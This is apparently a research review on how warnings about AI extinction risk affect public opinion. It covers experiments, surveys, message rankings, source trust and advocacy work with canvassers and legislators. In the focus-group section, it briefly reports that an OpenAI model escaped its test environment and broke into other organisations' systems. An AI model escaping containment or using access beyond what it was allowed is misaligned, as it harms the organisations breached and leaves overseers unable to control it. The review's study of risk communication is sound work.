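The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. Two of the neutral packets used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other two replaced these with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. A volunteer who tells the nurse that an AI system "wants" something may be speaking loosely, but the word alone probably won't change how worried the nurse is.

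Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles partly because an earlier experiment had shown that such material can change opinions. In that experiment, in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a 426-word article on the benefits of AI, a 405-word article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition. They then answered on seven-point scales:

| Compared with the definition alone | Benefits article | Risks article |
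|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Supports further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Thinks federal regulation is important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Thinks scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article had about twice the effect of the benefits article on expectations. Its effect on support for regulation was much smaller, perhaps because most people already wanted regulation. The risks article covered surveillance, mistakes, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write, so the result shows that bad news about AI in general is persuasive but provides little evidence about messages on extinction.

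The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply that rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient than the control group, so random assignment no longer fully guarantees that the groups were alike.

The three experiments show that warnings about AI raise concern, whether people read a few headlines or several pages. The results agree with the small rise in AI Impacts' survey and show no sign of backfire. All three experiments measured beliefs or policy views immediately after reading, so it is unknown whether readers would have ranked AI any higher among their political priorities or done anything about it.

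### Bringing a distant danger close

Concern about an AI catastrophe may remain just an opinion because the danger feels remote and nobody has lived through one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for this lack of experience by having people write about a disaster as if it had happened to them. Their two experiments concerned cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so any conclusion about AI risk is an inference.

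Participants first answered questions about their own lives. A language model used each participant's answers to write the opening of a story, which the participant then continued. In the first experiment, for example, the story began with a specialist's appointment that was 14 months away because cuts had reduced the number of doctors in training. Whenever the participant paused, the model suggested the next few words, which the participant could accept or ignore. The model mostly contributed concrete details, and the participants contributed feelings and a first-person point of view.

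Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a finished story on the same subject. The other used the same writing tool on something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which shows whether the writing alone had any effect. The results are in standard deviations:

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cyberattack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
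| Felt closer to the problem than those who read a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closer than those who wrote about something else | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Supported action more than those who read a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Supported action more than those who wrote about something else | 0.10 (not clearly above zero) | 0.67 |

The messages made the problem feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for action rose strongly in only one. So making a danger feel close is not enough by itself to change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also measured support with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, so part of the difference may come from better measurement.

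Familiarity with the subject probably mattered as well. On science funding, the personal story increased support among people who knew little about the subject (0.32 compared with reading a story) but hardly at all among the rest. Loss of control over AI is also unfamiliar to most people, so a personal story might have more effect on that topic.

A satellite failure, however, is easy to describe in a personal story. The writer's phone loses its map, the card reader in the shop stops working, and she has to get home. Nobody would survive extinction to describe it, so a personal story about AI would have to end earlier, perhaps on the day the hospital's systems stop accepting instructions from staff. A vivid story also raises a problem of honesty, because it can make an event feel likely without giving any reason to think it is. The satellite story at least began with a kind of attack that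 experts had already described in detail.

### What a ranking can show

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide the strongest evidence against talking about extinction. The researchers asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI and had no obvious reason to prefer that result.

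The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw a random four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling. Respondents did this 15 times, with a new random set each time, so each person saw each message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

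If a message appears 100 times, and people call it the most compelling 30 times and the least compelling 20 times, it scores 0.10. People have to choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking for ratings out of ten, because some people give everything an eight.

But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always average zero. About half of the 18 messages would score below zero even if all of them were excellent, and one would still come top if all of them were useless. MaxDiff compares the messages only with each other, not with giving people no message at all.

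The invented figures below show the share of people who would sign a petition after reading a message. In all three cases the order is jobs, children, extinction:

| Message | All three help | Extinction has no effect | Extinction backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Children | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Extinction | 15% | 10% | 7% |

A MaxDiff survey could give the same ranking in each case. Only the top row distinguishes the cases, and filling it in requires a control group. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme", but their test shows only that people found the other messages more compelling.

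A message with a low score can also have a committed minority of supporters. Suppose 20 people in 100 find a message about extinction the most compelling of four and 45 find it the least compelling, giving it a score of −0.25. A blander message that 12 people find most compelling and 10 find least compelling scores 0.02, although fewer people are enthusiastic about it. A campaign that needs a majority should prefer the blander message, but one that needs a few hundred volunteers might do better with the message about extinction.

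Participants said which message would move them, but they were not given a petition to sign. People are not very good at predicting what will move them, and in the British petition experiments the chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their own focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that ranked first may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to call a legislator.

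With three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also change a theme's rank. One of the mental health messages had someone say that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it pulled the theme's average well down; without it, the average would have been about zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted weapon that kills millions is also a catastrophic risk, so the last-place ranking of these particular existential risk messages does not show that people dismiss catastrophe in general.

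The low rank looks solid. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. But the ranking may have changed since the survey, which took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, almost a year before the warnings of September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI companies were by then increasingly hearing such warnings as a safety alarm.

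### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened to the audience's opinions. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections. The audience asked questions at the end.

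People gave anonymous answers on their phones before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

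| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The lack of a control group makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Random variation is unlikely to explain all of it, since so few people lowered their estimates. Politeness is a more plausible explanation, because the audience had just spent an hour with a man who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and the survey then asked them whether he was right. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

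The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already about 50% before anyone spoke. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a large 2023 survey. Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and Soares runs an institute that campaigns on the issue, though they describe most of these limitations openly.

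People who said they had known little about the topic changed their views most. This fits the satellite experiment, where people who knew less also changed their views more. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose opinion had just changed a lot might well decide that she had known little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge had no effect.

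The fall among experts is too slight to interpret. Eight of the ten did not change their answers, and the other two dropped by about 20 points each, which is one answer box in the middle of the scale. Unlike most persuasive messages, the event was two-sided, and estimates rose even though Kestin had raised objections. Counterarguments lowered estimates in AI Impacts' survey, but one difference is that Soares was at the event to reply.

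### When something actually happened

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to make AI risk plausible to the general public, many of whom think it is science fiction. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial as they listen, so that researchers can see which sentences persuade them and which put them off. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first in late July 2026 and again in August.

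The July script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe. Its evidence was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the two rounds, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. Engagious replaced the three executives with that story. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed believable, and conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation.

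This is a useful lead, but the evidence for it is weak. Engagious gives no number of participants and no scores, and it did not randomly assign people to the scripts. The August script also replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising, which did better. It also said that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Admitting that a claim sounds absurd may make people more willing to consider it, which could account for some of the improvement.

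A randomised test would be easy to arrange. One group would hear the script with the incident, another would hear it with the executives' warnings, and a third would hear it with neither. If the incident did make the difference, a volunteer could answer the nurse's complaint about hype by pointing to something that has already happened. But a program that breaks out of a test shows only that developers can lose control of a system for a while. The volunteer would still have to persuade the nurse that they could lose it permanently.

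### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail for psychological reasons, mainly that people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. If so, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get brief attention and then be dismissed.

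If that were generally true, people who read about AI catastrophe should end up no more worried than people who didn't, but in the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi they ended up more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, even though few subjects are a stronger reminder of death. They reply that people in 1983 knew what a bombed city looked like, and many had lived in one. That may be right, but it is a different explanation, in which people respond to a deadly threat when they can picture it. The trouble with AI would then be that it is hard to picture rather than that it is deadly.

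Research on **fear appeals**, messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them, provides a broader test. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 papers, most of them on health, with about 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of d = 0.29 compared with milder messages or none. The paper also found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

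The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. Such advice addresses what psychologists call **efficacy**, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it. Frightening messages without this advice were weaker but still worked on average, so the pooled results only partly support an older theory that predicted they would do harm. According to that theory, people who can't reduce a danger will try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the danger or thinking about something else.

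Efficacy is harder to offer for AI risk than for health, because a smoker can lower his own risk by quitting, while one letter to a senator may change nothing. If the health results carry over, a warning also needs to show people that they can affect the outcome. "AI could kill everyone" might become "AI could kill everyone, the Senate is considering a bill that would require safety tests, and your senator hasn't decided how to vote." Every part of that has to be true, so a campaign can't use this message if there is no such bill.

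Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person's effort makes almost no difference there either. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best method depended on what they measured:

- **Belief** in climate change rose most, by about 2%, when people thought about how it would affect them personally.
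- **Support for policies** rose most, by nearly 3%, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation.
- **Willingness to share** information about the climate rose most, by about 12%, after a gloomy account of the consequences.
- **Effort**, which meant doing a tedious task to have real trees planted, did not rise after any of the interventions, and several reduced it.

The gloomy message did best at making people want to share it, which is the response least likely from people who were shutting it out. But sharing takes a few seconds, and nothing in the study got people to do more of the boring work. If AI is similar, a frightening message may spread easily and still leave a campaign short of volunteers. Observers could mistake this for avoidance, especially if they judge a message by how many people march. Trippenbach and colleagues take the absence of mass protest and the small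 number of internet searches for "AI extinction" as signs that people reject the message. The same signs would appear if people believed the message but didn't know what to do.

These experiments could hardly detect avoidance by people who scroll past anything about the end of the world, because such people never become part of the samples. The experiments paid participants to read, and some excluded those who read carelessly. Hou and colleagues, for example, analysed only participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

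In September 2026, an AI researcher's extinction warning went viral, which suggests that people don't always look away from such messages. Fortune (2026) examined why it spread when at least four earlier safety-motivated resignations or group statements from leading AI companies had drawn less of a response. One difference it noted was that Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly backed the claim. But viral posts can't show how many people saw the warning and moved on, and those who shared it may already have been worried. Researchers could measure whether people look away by showing them a page of headlines, varying only whether one mentions extinction, and recording who clicks on it.

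## Trust in the people who give the warning

The warning that went viral in September 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and it may have spread partly because of who he was. Few people can check whether an AI system could escape human control, so they judge the person warning them as well as the argument.

### Competence, honesty and shared interest

A listener may think that a speaker doesn't know what he's talking about, doesn't believe what he says, or wants something that would be bad for her. The head of an AI company knows far more about AI than the volunteer at the street stall, but he makes money from it. The nurse may find the volunteer kind and sincere and still suspect that he knows only what he heard on a podcast.

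In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. Some students thought an article on atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net shift in opinion was roughly three times as large when students trusted the source. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their source. A message can also keep much of its effect when people distrust its source, as it did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment.

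Consumer researchers use the term **persuasion knowledge** for what people believe about how others try to influence them. When listeners notice a motive, they interpret everything else differently. The nurse likes being asked about her ward, then sees the clipboard and wonders whether the volunteer cared about her answer. She now thinks him less honest, although his knowledge of AI hasn't changed.

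Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on sponsored content, advertising that resembles ordinary articles or posts. Telling people about the sponsorship lowered their opinion of the source and the brand, made the content seem less credible and increased resistance. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, notes that most studies find effects in the same direction but that their results vary considerably. Both meta-analyses concern marketing, so a campaigner with nothing to sell may lose less when people notice the aim.

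Some of this discounting is reasonable. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance he would warn if the danger is real ÷ chance he would warn if it isn't)

Suppose the nurse starts with a 10% estimate that AI could cause a catastrophe. The other figures are also invented.

| What she thinks of the speaker | Chance he would warn if the danger is real | Chance he would warn if it isn't | Her estimate afterwards |
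|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who says what he believes | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| An executive who warns because it helps sales | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| An employee who gives up a fortune to warn people | 10% | 1% | 53% |

The salesman would give his warning whether or not the danger was real, so it is almost worthless as evidence and she has good reason to ignore it. But that doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, so the warning doesn't lower her estimate.

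### Whom Americans believe about AI

Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 people whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts were trusted by 43%, the federal government by 20% and AI companies by 15%, the lowest share for any institution. Anthropic is an AI company and had no reason to want that result. Fathom (2025) asked about trust to govern AI and found a much smaller gap, with 56% trusting independent experts and 50% trusting tech companies.

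Trusting someone to make decisions is different from believing their warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closer to measuring belief in warnings by asking 2,000 adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies. One in five trusted nobody. That share was higher among conservatives (29%) and people very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%), so a campaign can't assume that people who share its worries will trust it.

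Expertise doesn't guarantee trust either. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was concern that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. Campaigners who persuade people that AI research is dangerous may therefore also reduce trust in the AI researchers they quote.

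### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Many people are suspicious of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what the companies were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI, and 78% said the companies wanted more power for themselves. But 71% said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% attributed both motives to them.

The same suspicion extends to their warnings. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that calling AI immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. That helps the companies raise money, though it frightens consumers. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, called the warnings part fundraising, part self-justification and part ego. Axios added that the warnings might simply be honest.

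In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune on 9 October, Serazio (2026) made the more careful version of this argument. Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies and need to believe that the product is extraordinary. A technology powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. He also pointed out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed an open letter with similar warnings in March 2023. He said the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

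Six days later, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered commentators who think the companies are bluffing. He made three arguments:

- **Outsiders are worried too.** In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Others have given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.
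- **The executives were worried first.** Dario Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he didn't work in tech. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of his fear of an arms race between companies and his hope that they would cooperate.
- **The plot would be stupid.** Axios's reporting partly supports this, since several AI executives privately feared that public anger could produce a movement to ban AI. But a message that alienates voters can still attract investors.

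The first argument is weaker than Alexander makes it sound. He says outsiders are just as concerned as company employees but gives no matching survey of employees. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier survey in the same series for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns that researchers described and found that misuse was a frequent worry, a very different picture from the headlines. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, describes a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. These findings are compatible with Alexander's, because a researcher may say 10% when asked about extinction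 and still spend more time worrying about misuse.

The second argument is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, since he could hardly have invented the worry to sell a product that didn't exist. But Alexander's evidence of honesty doesn't answer Serazio, whose argument is about who benefits and doesn't depend on Amodei lying. The nurse could accept both and conclude that Amodei is sincere and that his company profits from his sincerity.

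Sincerity also doesn't rule out **regulatory capture**, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. R Street Institute argues that rules meant to reduce AI risk carry a big risk of capture. An executive who truly fears catastrophe may still favour rules that his company can afford and smaller rivals can't. But accusations of capture can be self-serving too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industry interests that complain of capture to block regulation. It is more useful to ask who would bear the costs of the proposed rule. If it binds only the largest developers, it is unlikely to be a scheme to keep small ones out.

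### Why executives persuaded liberals and not conservatives

The AI executives whom Engagious quoted in its first focus groups convinced liberals more than conservatives. Yet CBS News found that liberals were more suspicious of AI companies, with 86% of liberals and 75% of conservatives saying the companies wanted more power for themselves.

One possibility is that liberals heard the warnings as a confession. When Axios covered the September warnings, it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would think this was meant to promote the aircraft. Someone who already thinks a company is dangerous may find its own admission especially convincing. Similarly, a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues found that even a convicted criminal was persuasive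 when he argued for giving the courts more power.

The warnings may also have sounded to conservatives like the start of an argument for more government. Engagious reports that conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" as a concept. Liberals, too, questioned whether companies would obey the rules and whether the government could enforce them competently. Conservatives may also be warier of experts. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the focus groups are only weak evidence of a difference.

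Participants were sceptical of promises as well as warnings. Engagious also tested a script that made the optimists' case, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious was testing messages in favour of safety rules, though, and the optimists might have written a better script.

If a volunteer quotes an AI executive, the nurse can repeat her existing objection that companies exaggerate what they sell. She would at least need a different objection to an academic, or to someone who gave up money to speak.

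### What objectors said in 2023

Some people reject a warning without distrusting the person who gives it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans that year whether they agreed and why. Researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by reason, and an answer could include more than one.

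| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of it | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% |

Nearly all of the objections are about the claim or its importance, and distrust of the people giving the warning is not among the reported themes. A more trustworthy speaker would not have been enough to answer these objections. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent needs a reason to care about both. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, so they might have accepted a statement without it.

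Rethink Priorities points out that people's stated reasons can be rationalisations. These responses are also old enough that one person dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. Corporate motives may have become more prominent since then. When YouGov had an AI interview Americans about their attitudes to the technology, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives. But those interviews covered AI in general, so they can't show that people have come to trust extinction warnings less.

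### What listening buys

In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, good listening earned canvassers goodwill but did not make them more persuasive. One explanation is that listening doesn't show that someone knows the subject. If the volunteer listens carefully, the nurse learns that he is considerate and perhaps that he wants what's good for her, but not whether he understands AI, which she needs to know before she can rely on his word about it.

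Goodwill could still be useful later, if the two people meet again. A passer-by who enjoyed the first conversation may stop for another. A nurses' union that wants limits on hospital software may find the idea of extinction far-fetched but keep working with a group worried about it, because the group took the nurses' concerns seriously. A legislator's aide who felt heard in one meeting may answer the phone months later, when a bill is about to reach a vote.

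The value of listening well depends on how often people meet. Suppose a good first conversation raises the chance that someone will agree to a second from 30% to 45%. If volunteers talk to 1,000 strangers and find 100 of them again, listening well yields 15 extra conversations. A lobbyist who asks the same 20 aides for a meeting every month would get 3 extra each month, or 36 a year, if the advantage lasted. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that listening is worth more to the lobbyist.

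Nobody seems to have measured whether listening to people makes them more willing to hear from the same person again. The five-week follow-up by Santoro and colleagues didn't test this, but it did test whether opinions on immigration had changed.

A campaign could test fairly cheaply whether good listening builds trust in the volunteer or in the group. It would randomly assign people to a good listener or an ordinary one. A month later, half would get a request from the same volunteer and half from a stranger in the same group. If good listening made people more likely to agree to the request only when the same volunteer returned, they had come to trust the volunteer. If it also worked for the stranger, they had come to trust the group, which would be more useful to an organisation whose volunteers change often.

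### Choosing a message because it works

If people distrust talk of extinction, a campaigner can start with something they already worry about. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people worried about job loss, and people generally worried more about misuse of AI than about AI "going rogue". Jobs and children also came above extinction in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. Engagious opened its script with such concerns to gain credibility before introducing catastrophic risk.

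Supporters of this approach say it starts with what people already know. The nurse knows about her hospital's software, so it makes sense to begin there, much as a doctor might talk to a smoker about his breathlessness before mentioning cancer. Everyone has to choose what to say first, and starting with one true reason rather than another isn't lying.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches people to build AI systems, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He agrees that jobs and children deserve serious attention, but he asks whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever concern will sway people at that moment.

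Ng worries that alarming messages chosen for their effect lead to bad policy. He says oil companies spread exaggerated fears about nuclear power, which held back reactors and left millions to die early from the pollution of other fuels. Someone who fears loss of control of AI might see a similar danger in a campaign that frightens people about data centres' water use because the message tests well. The campaign may lead to rules about water without making AI any safer.

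Ng has interests of his own, and he supports a White House proposal to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development. That is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it, by the standard the nurse applies to Amodei.

His objection applies less to Engagious's script, which moves from jobs to catastrophe within a few minutes, so the audience hears the main concern before deciding anything. It applies more to a group that fears extinction but talks only about jobs, especially if its policy would do little for workers. A pause in AI development might slow job losses, so a volunteer can honestly give jobs as a reason to support it. But a kill switch for emergencies would not save anybody's job, so if the nurse signs a petition for one because she is worried about layoffs, the volunteer has misled her, even if everything he said about layoffs was true.

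Listening raises a similar problem. A volunteer might ask a woman what worries her, then build on whichever answer suits him. He is then also searching for the message that works, one person at a time. She may think they are just talking, without realising that he is following a method. He has the kind of stake in her decision that Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors about.

The usual reply to both complaints is that the volunteer can be open about his aims. He might begin, "My biggest worry is that we lose control of this technology and it kills people on a huge scale. We're asking for a pause. A lot of people I meet are more worried about their jobs, and I think that's a good reason too. What about you?" The nurse then knows what he wants and why, and if he says the same to everyone, he also passes Ng's test of consistency. But she still can't tell which of her answers he will follow up.

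Openness probably makes the volunteer less persuasive. Disclosing sponsorship lowered credibility in the studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled, and the volunteer's first sentence contains the claim that many people find hardest to believe. The effect may be small at a stall with a banner, where passers-by can already guess what he wants. A group could measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to open with either jobs or the group's main concern. A week later, the group would tell everyone who signed what it is most worried about and ask whether they wanted to keep their names on the petition.

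## What follows for advocacy groups and policy campaigns

Groups that warn the public about AI can't wait for the missing experiments. They already run street stalls, brief legislators and pay YouTubers, and some have published what they learned. Their reports cover people experimenters haven't studied, such as members of parliament. But the reports lack control groups, so a good result may reflect who agreed to talk or what was in the news that month.

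### Predictions for five audiences

The table lists predictions based on the research. "Tested on AI risk" means a randomised experiment used warnings about AI catastrophe. "Tested elsewhere" means the experiments were about other topics. "Untested" means nobody has controlled evidence either way.

| Audience | Aim | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Belief | A plain warning raises concern on average | Tested on AI risk |
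| Newcomers | Belief | Explaining the danger changes more minds than opening with questions | Tested elsewhere |
| Sceptics | Belief | Answering a person's own reason for doubt weakens the doubt | Tested elsewhere |
| Worried people who do not act | Action | Help with one particular action does more than further facts about the danger | Tested elsewhere |
| AI researchers | A decision about their own work | Drawing out their own worries helps those who are undecided | Untested |
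| Legislators | Public support for a measure | A private briefing that ends in a specific request wins signatures | Untested |

A volunteer at a stall doesn't know which row describes the person in front of him, so he has to find out before choosing a message. Asking "What have you heard about this?" may be enough.

### Talking to strangers

In spring 2026, volunteers worried about AI risk canvassed for Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written legislation to regulate AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. One volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours for various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue catch on like this. About 90% of the voters had a full conversation about AI. The canvasser told them that people could lose control of AI and that the companies building it don't know how it works, but didn't ask anyone to agree that extinction was a bigger worry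 than unemployment.

The canvasser counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, but the count relied only on the canvasser's own judgment of who had become more likely to vote for Bores. Most of these voters had also chosen to stop and read a flyer, and many had probably already heard that the race was about AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group backed by technology investors had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him.

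The voters may also have meant something else by "losing control". A reader of the canvasser's account suggested that most people would think of employers and governments using AI on them, which they already can't control. A canvasser could find out by asking, "What do you picture when you hear that?"

PauseAI's guide for local organisers recommends persuasive outreach to strangers. Its model speech sets out the problem, a solution, a strategy and the reason for urgency, then ends with an immediate next step for the audience, such as coming to a meeting next Saturday. Organisers adapt the problem to the audience, for example by talking more about automation to a trade union. For new volunteers, the guide instead advises organisers to meet each one individually, ask about their interests and motives, and only then suggest a role.

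That order fits the evidence better than the reverse. A passer-by may have no reasons of her own for an organiser to draw out, but a new volunteer has already decided to help and has to choose how.

### Talking to AI researchers

Listening should work better with AI researchers than with the public, because researchers know things that are relevant to the danger. An advocate who asks careful questions might remind an engineer of a test result that troubled her, and she may also raise an objection the advocate hasn't considered.

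In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI might be hard to control and asked for their responses. Five to six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up survey said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The same year, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described his conversations with more than 100 academics. They responded better when he explained the problem than when he tried to convince them, and technical discussion interested them more than alarm did.

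Both accounts are encouraging, but they can't show that listening made the difference. Gates made arguments as well as asking questions, and people often misjudge what changed their minds. Hobbhahn was judging his own conversations. The accounts also predate most of the public warnings, so a researcher today has probably heard the arguments already and may have settled on an answer.

### Briefing legislators

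ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has published the most detailed record of work with legislators. Its staff started with no contacts in the UK Parliament. They wrote to members, met with those who agreed, briefed them on the risk of extinction, and asked them to sign a statement.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by May 2026, after about three staff held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the parliamentarians they met who didn't already support the campaign signed afterward. The post ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns at gaining supporters, with about 94 a year compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post and chose the campaigns for comparison,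 and they disclose the connection.

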